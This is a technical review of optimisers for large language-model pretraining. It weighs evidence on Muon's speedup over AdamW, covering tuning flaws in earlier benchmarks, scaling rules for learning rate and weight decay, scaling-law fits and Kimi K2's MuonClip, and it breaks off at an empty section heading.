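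| Chinchilla ratio | AdamW | NAdamW | SOAP | Muon | Muon's token speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.940 | 2.886 | 1.18 |
| 2× | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.829 | 2.827 | 1.12 |
| 4× | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.783 | 2.780 | 1.13 |
| 8× | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 1.10 |

The gains were larger in the smaller models. The matrix-aware methods were typically about 1.3 times as efficient as AdamW, and no optimiser exceeded 1.4 times. Methods that treat each weight separately averaged below 1.2. Lion and Adam-mini were at most 5% slower than AdamW, which is a good result for methods that save memory. Sophia gave no significant speedup in models under half a billion parameters.

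The speedup of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters is uncertain. At 8×, it depends on a loss difference of 0.004, and the tuning procedure ignored improvements of up to 0.003. If Muon's loss were 0.003 higher or lower, its speedup would be 1.02 or 1.18, respectively. SOAP's poor result at 1× may come from a badly predicted setting, since SOAP had only one run at each length. Khona and colleagues found Muon and SOAP consistently ahead of AdamW in models with several billion parameters, so it is disputed whether the advantage keeps shrinking as models grow.

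NAdamW differs from AdamW only in using Nesterov momentum, yet at 1.2 billion parameters and 8× it finished within 0.001 of Muon. Muon also uses Nesterov momentum, so part of its lead over plain AdamW may come from that rather than from its treatment of matrices. The matrix treatment clearly helps in shorter runs, since Muon beat NAdamW by 0.016 at 1×.

Wen and colleagues also report that Muon, the best optimiser in short runs, falls behind SOAP and Kron at high data ratios. They suggest that averaging squared gradients, which Muon does not do, helps in long runs. At 520 million parameters and a data ratio of 1×, Muon's loss was 0.006 lower than SOAP's and 0.011 lower than Kron's. At 8×, SOAP's loss was 2.899, and Muon and Kron were both at 2.900. The pattern is the same at the other sizes, where Muon trails by at most 0.002. Muon's early lead clearly disappears, but these margins are too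 small to establish that SOAP or Kron is better.

A lower loss matters only if the model becomes more useful. Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models trained to 8× averaged 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon on ten standard tests. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports a different result for models of the same size and run length after fine-tuning, a further stage of training on example answers. When both models were fine-tuned with AdamW, the one pretrained with Muon scored higher than the one pretrained with AdamW on school mathematics problems (30.8% against 27.8%) and on a set of programming tasks (33.3% against 27.0%). Wen and colleagues' tests mostly involve choosing between given answers, so they may not measure the same skills.

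### Three faults in earlier comparisons

**Untuned baselines.** Many papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020, which gives small models a peak learning rate of 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues retuned only that number for a 100-million-parameter model, AdamW became up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of these papers claimed for a new optimiser. In their own runs with 130 million parameters, AdamW worked well with a learning rate of 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

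They went through the earlier claims one by one:

| Optimiser | Claimed speedup | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| MARS, Cautious, FOCUS, block-wise Adam | 2× | AdamW's learning rate close to the GPT-3 recipe |
| Sophia | 2× | Learning rate tuned, but poorly shuffled text made higher rates unstable |
| Muon (Moonshot AI) | 2× | Low AdamW learning rate; some runs compared before it had fully decayed |
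| SWAN, Dion | 2–3× | Runs shorter than 1× Chinchilla |
| SPlus | 2× | Constant learning rate throughout |
| SOAP | 1.4× | Little difference: 1.2–1.3× in the retest |

SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim held up best. Muon's original result, a 1.3-fold speedup in a contest to train a small GPT-2 model quickly, was also close to what Wen and colleagues found. The claim that Muon gives a twofold speedup came later, from a comparison in which AdamW's learning rate was below 0.001 for models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, whereas Wen and colleagues used 0.002 for a model of 1.2 billion.

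**Shared settings.** Giving every optimiser the same hyperparameters can make a comparison unfair, because the same value can affect each one differently. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and Kron with about 0.5, compared with roughly 0.1 for AdamW in most of the smaller models. A test that fixes weight decay at 0.1 therefore favours AdamW over Lion and Kron. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW worked best with 0.2. Using the conventional 0.1 raised its loss at 1× from 2.905 to 2.916, which would have increased Muon's lead by more than half.

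Results are just as sensitive to the learning rate. With 520 million parameters at 8×, doubling SOAP's learning rate raised its loss from 2.899 to 2.906, the same as MARS's, although training remained stable. Such a change can easily reverse a ranking, as Muon's longest run with 130 million parameters shows. Wen and colleagues write that NAdamW beat Muon at 16×, and it did, by 3.200 to 3.202, when Muon's learning rate was 0.008. But their appendix also lists a Muon run at half that rate, which reached 3.192.

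Comparing optimisers before training ends can be misleading. A high learning rate keeps the loss up until the rate decays, so a run can look worse halfway through and still finish with a lower loss. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of two optimisers cross more than once during the decay.

Weight decay contributes to these crossings. In the Weights & Biases run records that Wen and colleagues published for *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, it raises the loss before the learning rate comes down and lowers it at the end. A comparison of two optimisers at the midpoint would therefore tend to favour whichever had too little weight decay.

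### A second benchmark with a different winner

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) compared a similar set of optimisers in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Two methods that treat each weight separately ranked highest by final loss after equal numbers of tokens. The paper does not convert the differences in loss into speedups. They trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours. Their main models had 124 million to 720 million parameters, and they also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 520 million.

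AdEMAMix was the best overall. It adds to AdamW a second momentum term that averages gradients over roughly 1,000 to 10,000 steps instead of ten. At 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, MARS came a close second, and both were well ahead of the rest. Muon consistently beat AdamW when it applied weight decay to the weight matrices, but often fell behind without it, as in Jordan's original version. At 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla length, but not in longer ones. The ranking for the mixture-of-experts model closely resembled that for the small dense models, except that SOAP finished ahead of AdEMAMix in the longest run.

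The two groups agree that some optimisers, including MARS and Muon with weight decay, beat a tuned AdamW. They also agree that weight decay should not be zero and that the learning rate should end far below the usual tenth of its peak. Semenov and colleagues also found that details of the set-up can change the winner. SOAP's inventors had reported that it beat AdamW at the Chinchilla length. Semenov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 583-million-parameter model, and AdamW beat SOAP after they raised weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak and dropped an extra term from the loss.

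Wen et al. and Semenov et al. disagree about whether matrix-aware methods are best. Wen et al. attribute this mainly to batch size. Semenov et al. did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen et al. used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which favours methods that average or correct gradients, such as AdEMAMix and MARS.

Batch size is a weaker explanation at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues point instead to learning rates. Semenov and colleagues carried over values of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues usually found 0.004 to 0.008 best at 520 million parameters. A sweep by Semenov and colleagues with the 124-million-parameter model gives this explanation some support. SOAP and Muon both did best at 0.002, the highest value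 tested, so their true optima may be higher.

Their long runs have a related weakness, because they mostly reused settings tuned near the Chinchilla length. When they retuned the smallest model for 16.8 billion tokens, SOAP and Muon closed part of the gap to AdEMAMix. AdamW's win over SOAP in the longer runs may therefore reflect settings tuned for shorter ones. Wen and colleagues retuned for each training length on models of up to 520 million parameters, which makes their evidence on long runs stronger, and their batch sizes are closer to those of large training runs. But they did not test AdEMAMix, so their results cannot show that Muon or SOAP would beat it.

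### Retesting scaled weight decay for Muon

A more recent case shows how much of a gain can disappear even when both sides use Muon. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, changed only Muon's weight decay, multiplying it by the current learning rate divided by its peak:

W ← (1 − λ ηₜ² / η_max) W

When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, ordinary weight decay has also fallen to a tenth of its peak, while scaled weight decay has fallen to a hundredth.

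The argument for the change is that constant decay pulls the weights towards zero until the end, so training ends in a compromise between minimising the loss and keeping the weights small. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. With λ = 0.1, gradient descent with ordinary decay heads for w = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Apte proves that, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, scaled decay fades quickly enough for w to reach 1. As Apte notes, Aaron Defazio had already proposed the same rule to stop gradients growing late in training.

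Apte tested it on mixture-of-experts models with 73 million to 932 million parameters, trained on more than 600 tokens per active parameter. The new version reached ordinary Muon's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps, a 1.3 to 1.4 times speedup in steps. The gain tended to rise with model size. Both versions used the same learning rate and a λ of 0.1.

But at the same λ, scaled decay applies about 27% less total decay under a typical cosine schedule. If a λ of 0.1 is too strong for these runs, scaled decay could perform better simply because it is weaker.

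In November, Xin (2026) separated the two effects in *Tune the Baseline First*. For each method, Xin searched jointly over the learning rate and its product with λ, which avoids the weakness of changing one setting at a time. The models had only 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. Xin measured loss in bits per byte of text.

With shared settings, scaled decay beat constant decay by 0.035 bits per byte on the smallest model, equivalent to a compute speedup of 1.52 times. Tuning both methods reduced the difference to 0.0026 bits per byte and the speedup to 1.03 times. The shared settings had given both methods too much decay. The best product was about 0.26 times the shared value for scaled decay and 0.19 times for constant decay, so the shared value had hurt the constant-decay baseline more. The remaining gain appears to be real, since scaled decay won in all four pairs of runs.

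For the larger models, Xin kept the learning rate fixed and tuned only the product. The table uses that simpler method for all three sizes, so its first row differs slightly from the result of the full search.

| Active parameters | Lead with shared settings | Lead after tuning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
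| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

About 90% of the gain vanished at the smallest size, but the remainder grew with the model. That growth is tentative because Xin had one run per setting at the two larger sizes, and three of the four best settings there lay outside the range tested. Apte's models had 30 million to 310 million active parameters and trained about five times as long as Xin's relative to their size, so Xin's results do not refute a benefit at Apte's scale. They do show that Apte's figure of 29% could be mostly a tuning effect. Only a tuned comparison at that scale would settle whether it is.

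### Muon as the new baseline

This matters more now because Muon is replacing AdamW as the baseline for new optimisers. Apte describes large-scale training as shifting mainly to Muon, and Xin notes that Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The inventor of a new optimiser can now start from Muon's published settings, as earlier inventors started from the GPT-3 recipe.

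The differences to be measured have also become smaller. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) introduces FOAM, a cheaper relative of SOAP, and includes these losses for a 760-million-parameter model:

| Optimiser | Final loss | Lead over Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | −0.041 |
| Muon | 2.806 | – |
| AdaMuon (Muon with averaged squared gradients) | 2.799 | 0.007 |
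| FOAM | 2.796 | 0.010 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 0.015 |

In Wen and colleagues' runs with 1.2 billion parameters at 4×, doubling Muon's learning rate raised its loss by 0.013. An error of that size in the baseline could create or hide most of the differences between Muon and its successors, though not Muon's whole lead over AdamW.

Comparisons still often use the same settings for different optimisers. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), all six optimisers use a weight decay of 0.1, and the variants of Muon inherit most of its configuration. This can bias the result for or against the variants. If the settings suit Muon, its variants are at a disadvantage. If nobody tuned the settings for this model and run length, a variant can win because it happens to suit them better, as scaled weight decay did.

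### Is equal tuning the right test?

Comparing optimisers with equal tuning shows how well each can do after a long search, but nobody can run dozens of trials of a model that takes months to train. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) lists differences in tuning effort among the reasons it is hard to tell a better optimiser from a better-tuned baseline. A developer who can run few tuning trials may still reasonably prefer an optimiser that works well without them.

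Scaled weight decay looks better from this point of view than it does in Xin's tuned comparison. Apte fixed λ at 0.1 because public training recipes commonly use that value, and the new rule could bring a real saving for a developer who would otherwise have kept it. However, a developer who knows that weaker constant decay gives most of the same benefit can adopt that just as easily.

The evidence on which optimiser is easier to tune is mixed. Muon has fewer settings that need retuning as models grow. But in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) found that Muon did 13.7% worse with one setting drawn at random from a fixed pool than with the best setting in that pool, while AdamW did 7.5% worse. With the best of ten draws, the gap was less than 1% for both. The same number of trials may not mean equal tuning effort, because one optimiser's pool may contain a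 larger share of good settings.

Khona and colleagues avoid a separate search for each optimiser by matching the size of every optimiser's updates, as Moonshot AI's scaling factor does for Muon. This takes little enough compute to be practical for very large models. But Wen and colleagues found that AdamW can do better at higher learning rates than this kind of matching allows, so the comparison could understate AdamW's performance.

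Limited budgets also do not excuse researchers for using a baseline they already know is weak. Wen and colleagues point out that the first version of the MARS paper reported that raising AdamW's learning rate to 0.003 improved it significantly, yet for its main claim of a twofold speedup, the paper compared against AdamW at a lower rate.

A practical compromise is to tune both optimisers on small models, predict their settings for a larger one and compare them there. Developers choose settings for large runs in the same way. Xin tried this for the 15-million-parameter model. The predicted settings were too high for both methods. Compared with tuning at that size, they raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for constant decay and 0.0020 for scaled decay. Scaled decay's lead was 0.0045, close to the 0.0051 found by tuning at that size and far below the 0.0241 with shared settings.

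## Does the gain shrink as models grow?

Up to about 1.5 billion parameters, the gain from matrix-aware optimisers is probably close to constant, but the published results conflict. In February 2025, Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half of AdamW's compute. Wen and colleagues then found that the speedup, measured in tokens, fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues measured a steady speedup of 1.4 times over almost the same range of sizes, and showed that it could disappear when settings were scaled badly. If the gain does fade as models grow, small experiments will overstate the savings in the largest runs, where they matter most.

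### Moonshot AI's twofold gain

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, compared the two optimisers on five dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest read 8.9 billion tokens and the largest 38.9 billion, or 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. They searched a grid of settings for AdamW and reused the best ones for Muon, after rescaling Muon's updates so that the entries matched AdamW's in typical size. They then fitted the loss to the compute C:

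AdamW: L = 2.608 C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506 C^(−0.052)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute AdamW needs to match a Muon run:

C_AdamW / C_Muon = 2.09 × C_Muon^(−0.037)

The formulas give plausible losses if C is in petaFLOP/s-days, a common unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. On that assumption, the speedup is about 2.2 times for the smallest model and 2.0 times for the largest, close to the headline figure that Muon needs 52% of AdamW's compute.

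Taken literally, these fits predict a shrinking gain, but a constant gain could produce the same pattern. AdamW has the steeper slope, so the predicted speedup falls by 8% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be about 1.4 times for a run of 10²⁵ operations, though the exponents are given to only three decimals and the rounding alone allows anything from 1.1 to 1.7. The formulas also leave out the loss floor. The better optimiser is always nearer the floor, so its curve looks flatter even if the gain is constant. With a floor of 1.8, for example, a constant twofold gain would give slopes of 0.054 for AdamW and 0.049 for Muon when AdamW's loss is 2.5.

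Liu and colleagues had already traced one decline in Muon's gain to a training setting, weight decay. Jordan's original Muon had none, and its lead over AdamW faded as they trained larger models on more text. In a run with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned fastest at first, but some of its weights grew too large. Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW.

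They also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 15.3 billion parameters, 2.2 billion of them active, once with each optimiser. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored higher on a programming test (37.2% against 29.3%) and a mathematics test (19.8% against 16.1%), but about the same on general knowledge (60.4% against 60.2%). The comparison suggests that Muon still helps at this size, but it doesn't show by how much, because neither run had finished its learning-rate decay and test scores can't be converted into a speedup.

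### How the learning rate should change with size

Hyperparameter transfer means tuning settings on a small model and using a rule to adapt them to a large one. Qiu and colleagues extended an existing rule, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), to matrix-aware optimisers. Under μP, one training step should change each output of a layer by about the same amount, however wide the model is. Large models learn too slowly if the change shrinks with width, and become unstable if it grows.

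In a layer that turns d_in numbers, each roughly 1 in size, into d_out numbers, the gradient for a single training example has rank one because every row is a multiple of the input.

AdamW's first step sets each entry of the weight update to +1 or −1, before scaling by the learning rate η, with signs that line up with the input. The contributions of all d_in inputs to an output therefore add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by about η × d_in. To keep this change constant as d_in grows, η has to fall as 1/d_in.

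The gradient from a single input has one non-zero singular value, which Muon sets to 1. If the input's entries have a root-mean-square size of 1, its length is √d_in. A step with learning rate η then changes the layer's output for that input by a vector of length η√d_in, or η√(d_in/d_out) for each of the d_out entries. To keep this change the same size across matrices of different shapes, Muon's learning rate should be proportional to √(d_out/d_in), which stays the same when both sides of a matrix double.

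| Optimiser | Learning rate proportional to | If a square matrix doubles in width |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1/d_in | Halve |
| Muon | √(d_out/d_in) | Keep |
| SOAP on whole matrices | √(d_out/d_in) | Keep |
| SOAP on blocks of fixed size | 1/d_in | Halve |
| Shampoo, rescaled to Adam's step size | 1/d_in | Halve |

Depth needs a separate rule because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running signal, and a deeper model adds more of these outputs. Qiu and colleagues multiply each layer's output by 1/L, where L is the number of layers. This also makes the gradients inside the layers L times smaller, but the steps taken by AdamW, Muon and SOAP don't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so their learning rates can stay the same. Shampoo with the power −1/2 on both sides takes larger steps when gradients are smaller, so its learning rate has to fall as 1/L. In models with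 3 to 192 layers, these rules gave lower losses than leaving everything unscaled.

The derivation describes the start of training in an extremely wide network. Later in training, the updates of matrix-aware optimisers spread over many directions, and a rule derived for rank-one updates can fail. When Shampoo was rescaled to Adam's step size, wider models needed a higher learning rate than μP predicts. Splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size, or fixing the largest singular value of every update, mostly fixed this. Muon already controls the singular values, and its best learning rate barely changed as width rose from 128 to 4,096. Zhao (2026) notes in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* that, even for Muon, the usual rules do not guarantee that the weights themselves keep the right size throughout a long run.

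### Why weight decay should fall with width

Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of each weight at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction falls as 1/width for AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. A constant λ is about right for AdamW, because its learning rate already falls as 1/width. Muon's learning rate stays the same as width grows, so a constant λ makes decay too strong in wide models. The best fraction they found for Muon at a width of 512 was 0.032% per step. The rule gives 0.011% at a width of 1,536, so a developer who left λ unchanged would apply three times too much decay.

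No theory yet explains this rule, and it may partly reflect run length, because the wider models also trained on more text. When Qiu and colleagues instead fixed the compute, so that wider models trained on less text, the best fraction stayed constant.

### Matching AdamW's update size

Qiu and colleagues also argue that Moonshot AI's way of setting Muon's learning rate is wrong in principle. AdamW's updates concentrate on a few directions, whereas Muon's spread evenly over all of them. An update with entries of the same size therefore changes a layer's output much less with Muon, and the difference grows with the square root of the width. If AdamW's learning rate falls as 1/width, the effect of a matched Muon step shrinks as 1/√width, although it should stay constant. If AdamW's learning rate stays the same as width grows, the effect grows as √width. In their tests, the best learning rate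 shifted with width in both cases.

But the mistake was small over Moonshot AI's own range of models. From the smallest model to the largest, the width rose from 1,536 to 2,560 and the learning rate fell by 13%, so the effect of a Muon step in a square matrix grew by a factor of 0.87 × √(2,560/1,536), or 1.13. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that Liu and colleagues took their AdamW learning rates from fits to real runs and changed depth, batch size and run length along with width, which may explain why the settings carried over well.

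### What correct scaling preserved

To test the rules, Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model, then widened the model in three stages to 1.4 billion parameters. All the models had 32 layers and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At 190 million parameters, the losses were 3.236 for AdamW, 3.178 for Muon and Shampoo, and 3.175 for SOAP. With correct scaling, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as compute-efficient as AdamW, not counting the optimisers' own arithmetic.

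When the learning rate and weight decay stayed constant as the models grew, the speedup fell quickly. Correcting only one of these settings was not enough to prevent this. When Muon used the rule that suits AdamW, which scales both settings as 1/width, its speedup was less than 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters. Someone who saw only that result would conclude that Muon does not scale.

The scaled settings were close to the best for all four optimisers. Halving or doubling the learning rate or weight decay in the larger models never lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, which is about how much identical runs differ. But the best learning rate drifted slowly downwards, and Qiu and colleagues warn that their rule may break down at larger scales. The speedup at 1.4 billion parameters is also partly an extrapolation, because Muon's loss was lower than any AdamW run reached and the researchers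 had to extend AdamW's curve to find a match.

A further experiment gives a rough check. It compared AdamW and Muon at three compute budgets, using the best balance of model size and training text for each. AdamW did best at about 9.6 tokens per parameter and Muon at about 7.4, so a developer who switches to Muon should train a slightly larger model on less text. At the smallest budget, the best loss was 3.226 for AdamW and 3.157 for Muon. At the largest, which had about 11 times as much compute, the losses were 2.850 and 2.806. Converting these gaps using the slope of AdamW's losses gives Muon a speedup of about 1.5 times at the smallest budget and 1.4 times at the largest. That may be a slight decline, but three budgets are too few to establish a trend.

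### A constant factor or a better exponent?

Whether a gain lasts depends on the exponent of the curve that relates loss to compute. Suppose both optimisers follow L = kC^(−a) with the same exponent a but different constants k. AdamW then needs

C_AdamW / C_Muon = (k_AdamW / k_Muon)^(1/a)

times as much compute. C does not appear on the right, so the speedup is the same at every scale. If the exponents differ, the speedup grows or shrinks without limit as compute increases.

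*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, June 2026) includes fits that bear on whether the gain shrinks as models grow. A weight matrix has a magnitude and a direction. A step of a given length turns a matrix of small magnitude further than one of large magnitude, so the learning rate alone does not determine how fast the direction changes. The paper's method holds each matrix's magnitude constant, much as the related method Hyperball does, and learns separate multipliers for its rows and columns. It needs no weight decay and works with either AdamW or Muon.

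The new method was tested on mixture-of-experts models with 270 million to 810 million active parameters (1.2 to 6.7 billion in total), trained on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon (1.49 to 1.63 when the runs were resampled) and 2.01 times as much as Muon with the new method (1.94 to 2.11). The exponents relating loss to compute were nearly identical, at about 0.05. With that exponent, the two speedups correspond to losses 2.2% and 3.4% lower than AdamW's at equal compute.

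A better exponent would be worth much more in the long run. If Muon's exponent were 0.052 and AdamW's 0.050, the speedup would grow by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, so a speedup of 1.55 times would become 2.2 times after a ten-thousandfold increase. If Muon's exponent were 0.048 instead, the speedup would shrink to 1.07 times. Hägele and colleagues' runs span less than a hundredfold range of compute, which is too little to detect such a difference reliably. Their fits are evidence against a rapid change in the gain, but a slow change could still matter in the largest runs.

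The exact speedups also depend on how they scaled each optimiser. They reduced Muon's learning rate in proportion to 1/width, a rule that Qiu and colleagues found to be wrong. The largest model was twice as wide as the one they tuned, so its Muon learning rate was half what μP would give. The new method needed no adjustment for width. Muon's speedup of 1.55 may therefore be too low, and the new method's lead over Muon too large.

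### Extrapolating from separate fits

Wen and colleagues went further and predicted that Muon would have a higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which has separate terms for model size and text, to each optimiser. The fits give a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. That difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit on the data it was fitted to, which is 0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW.

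Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show why such predictions are fragile in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*. They used five optimisers to train models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. When they fitted a separate formula to each optimiser's runs, leaving out a single run could change the constants drastically. For AdamW, the constant in the model-size term was 4,966, give or take 4,612. The effects of a higher constant and a higher exponent nearly cancel within the tested range, so very different formulas fit the same runs.

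The fits for the floor E have the same problem. E should depend on the text and hardly at all on the optimiser, but Wen and colleagues' fits give 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon, while the separate fits by Volkova and colleagues give 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. The first pair implies that AdamW eventually reaches a lower loss, and the second implies that Muon does.

To fix this, they fit the exponents and the floor once, on AdamW, and describe every other optimiser by how much it effectively increases the model's size and the amount of training text. This predicted runs outside the fit much more accurately, which suggests that shared exponents are a reasonable approximation. The result cannot prove that the exponents are equal, because the method assumes they are.

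### Evidence for a growing gain

Some theoretical work predicts a better scaling exponent for Muon. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simplified regression problem in which only the last layer learns. On data with a spectrum like that of natural language, loss fell as model size to the power −0.31 with a stand-in for Muon and −0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also derives a steeper exponent for Muon, in a simplified model of how networks store and retrieve facts. Experiments on language models have not shown a difference nearly as large. One reason may be that Ramani and Jain ran the slower optimisers for 2,000 steps regardless of model size, so part of the gap could come from unfinished training. They leave open whether the effect carries over to language models.

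Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, found a large difference between AdamW and Muon inside real language models. They widened the feed-forward layers of a 160-million-parameter model in steps, up to eight times its basic width, and measured how many directions the layers' internal signals used. Their main measure, the "hard rank", equals n when the variation is spread evenly over n directions, and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. On rare tokens, it grew as width to the power 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon, so doubling the width raised the hard rank by about 36% with AdamW and about 100% with Muon.

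Jha and Reagen's own results suggest that using more directions does not lower the loss in proportion, so it may not make training much more efficient. With longer training, AdamW matched the loss of some versions of Dion, a relative of Muon, while its internal signals remained clearly different. They take this as evidence that models with equal loss can have different representations. If so, a better exponent for representations does not imply a better exponent for loss. They also widened only one kind of layer and kept the amount of text fixed, whereas developers enlarge whole models and train them on more text. Muon may well use width better in ways that improve other abilities, but the experiment does not show that its compute advantage grows with model size.

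### Why the results differ

The four main comparisons differ in much more than the size of their models.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Batch size (tokens) | Muon's settings in the largest model | Muon's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5 billion | 22–26 | 0.8–2.1 million | Copied from AdamW | About 2 (compute) |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13–1.2 billion | 20–160 | At least 0.4 million | Predicted from tuned smaller models | Up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 (tokens) |
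| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19–1.4 billion | 20 | 0.13 million | Scaled by μP from the smallest model | About 1.4 (compute) |
| Hägele and colleagues | 0.27–0.81 billion active | About 55 at the largest size | 0.5 million | Scaled as 1/width from the smallest model | 1.55 (compute) |

**A weak baseline** is the most likely reason for Moonshot AI's high figure, as Wen and colleagues argued. Qiu and colleagues' rule also suggests this. It gives AdamW a learning rate of 0.0013 at 1.4 billion parameters, whereas Moonshot AI used 0.0008 at 1.5 billion, with batches 16 times as large. Larger batches usually allow higher learning rates, so 0.0008 looks low. At a loss of 2.5, if AdamW's final loss were just 0.045 too high, a true speedup of 1.4 times would look like 2. Some of the difference may be real, though. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* reports that Muon's advantage holds steady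 or grows as batches get larger, and Moonshot AI used the largest batches of the four.

**Badly scaled settings** could explain part of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They retuned Muon's learning rate as models grew but not its weight decay, which would leave decay too strong in the wider models if Qiu and colleagues are right. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At 1.2 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1, Muon's lead of 0.019 in loss is equivalent to a compute speedup of about 1.14 times. A speedup of 1.4 times would require a loss a further 0.03 lower, and doubling Muon's learning rate in their runs at that size changed the loss by only 0.013. This explanation fits *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* better, which reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW. Its experiments used AdamW's rule to scale Muon's learning rate, so the true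 saving may be larger.

Longer training explains little of the conflict. Moonshot AI's runs were near a Chinchilla ratio of 1, and at that ratio Wen and colleagues found a token speedup of only 1.18 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

A narrowing gap in loss can also exaggerate the decline in speedup, because the same speedup produces a smaller difference as loss nears its floor. On AdamW's curve at 1.2 billion parameters, a constant token speedup of 1.18 times would shrink Muon's lead in loss from 0.019 at 1× to 0.007 at 8×. The measured lead at 8× was 0.004, so most of the narrowing would have happened even with a constant speedup.

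The lead also narrows in other kinds of model. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) describes a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer, trained on about 19 times the Chinchilla amount of data. Muon, applied only to the output matrices of the model's layers, still led by 0.017 at the end, though the gap was closing. In the image models of *PAN 2* (2026), a mixture of Muon and AdamW led AdamW by 0.010 at 185 million parameters and by 0.005 at 1.52 billion. Neither result alone shows that the speedup fell. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found lower losses with Muon at all four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters after the same number of steps, though not after the same amount of time.

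**A real but slow decline** in the speedup remains possible. Taken literally, Liu and colleagues' curves show the speedup falling by 8% with every tenfold increase in compute, and Qiu and colleagues' results at three compute budgets hint at a similar decline. At that rate, a speedup of 1.4 times at 1.4 billion parameters would disappear after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, at around 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Experiments with models of 1.5 billion parameters cannot rule this out, because an 8% change in the speedup changes the loss by only about 0.01, and a single poorly chosen setting can have as large an effect.

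## What do large training runs save once the extra cost is counted?

In large, well-engineered runs, Muon's extra work slows training by only a few per cent, so most of its saving in tokens should remain. The size of that saving is much less certain, because few developers have trained the same large model with AdamW for comparison. Developers already use Muon in runs of more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If its advantage shrinks slowly as runs get larger, it could have disappeared by that scale.

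### Kimi K2 and MuonClip

In 2025 Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. It has about a trillion parameters, but each token uses only 32 billion of them. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Plain Muon was not stable enough for a run of this size. The problem arose in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The model multiplies a query vector for one token by a key vector for another to get a score, called a logit, that determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. A logit depends on two weight matrices, so it quadruples if both double. In one of Moonshot AI's smaller trial runs with Muon, the largest logits passed 1,000. When logits are this large,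 a token takes information from only one other token, and a small change in the weights can abruptly switch which one. The loss may then spike, or training may fail.

MuonClip is Muon with a safeguard called QK-Clip. After each step, the training program looks up the largest logit S that each attention head produced. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel. If S is above 100, the program multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, it halves both sets of weights, and the same inputs would then give a logit of 100. According to Moonshot AI's technical report, the whole run finished without a loss spike.

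### What other developers report

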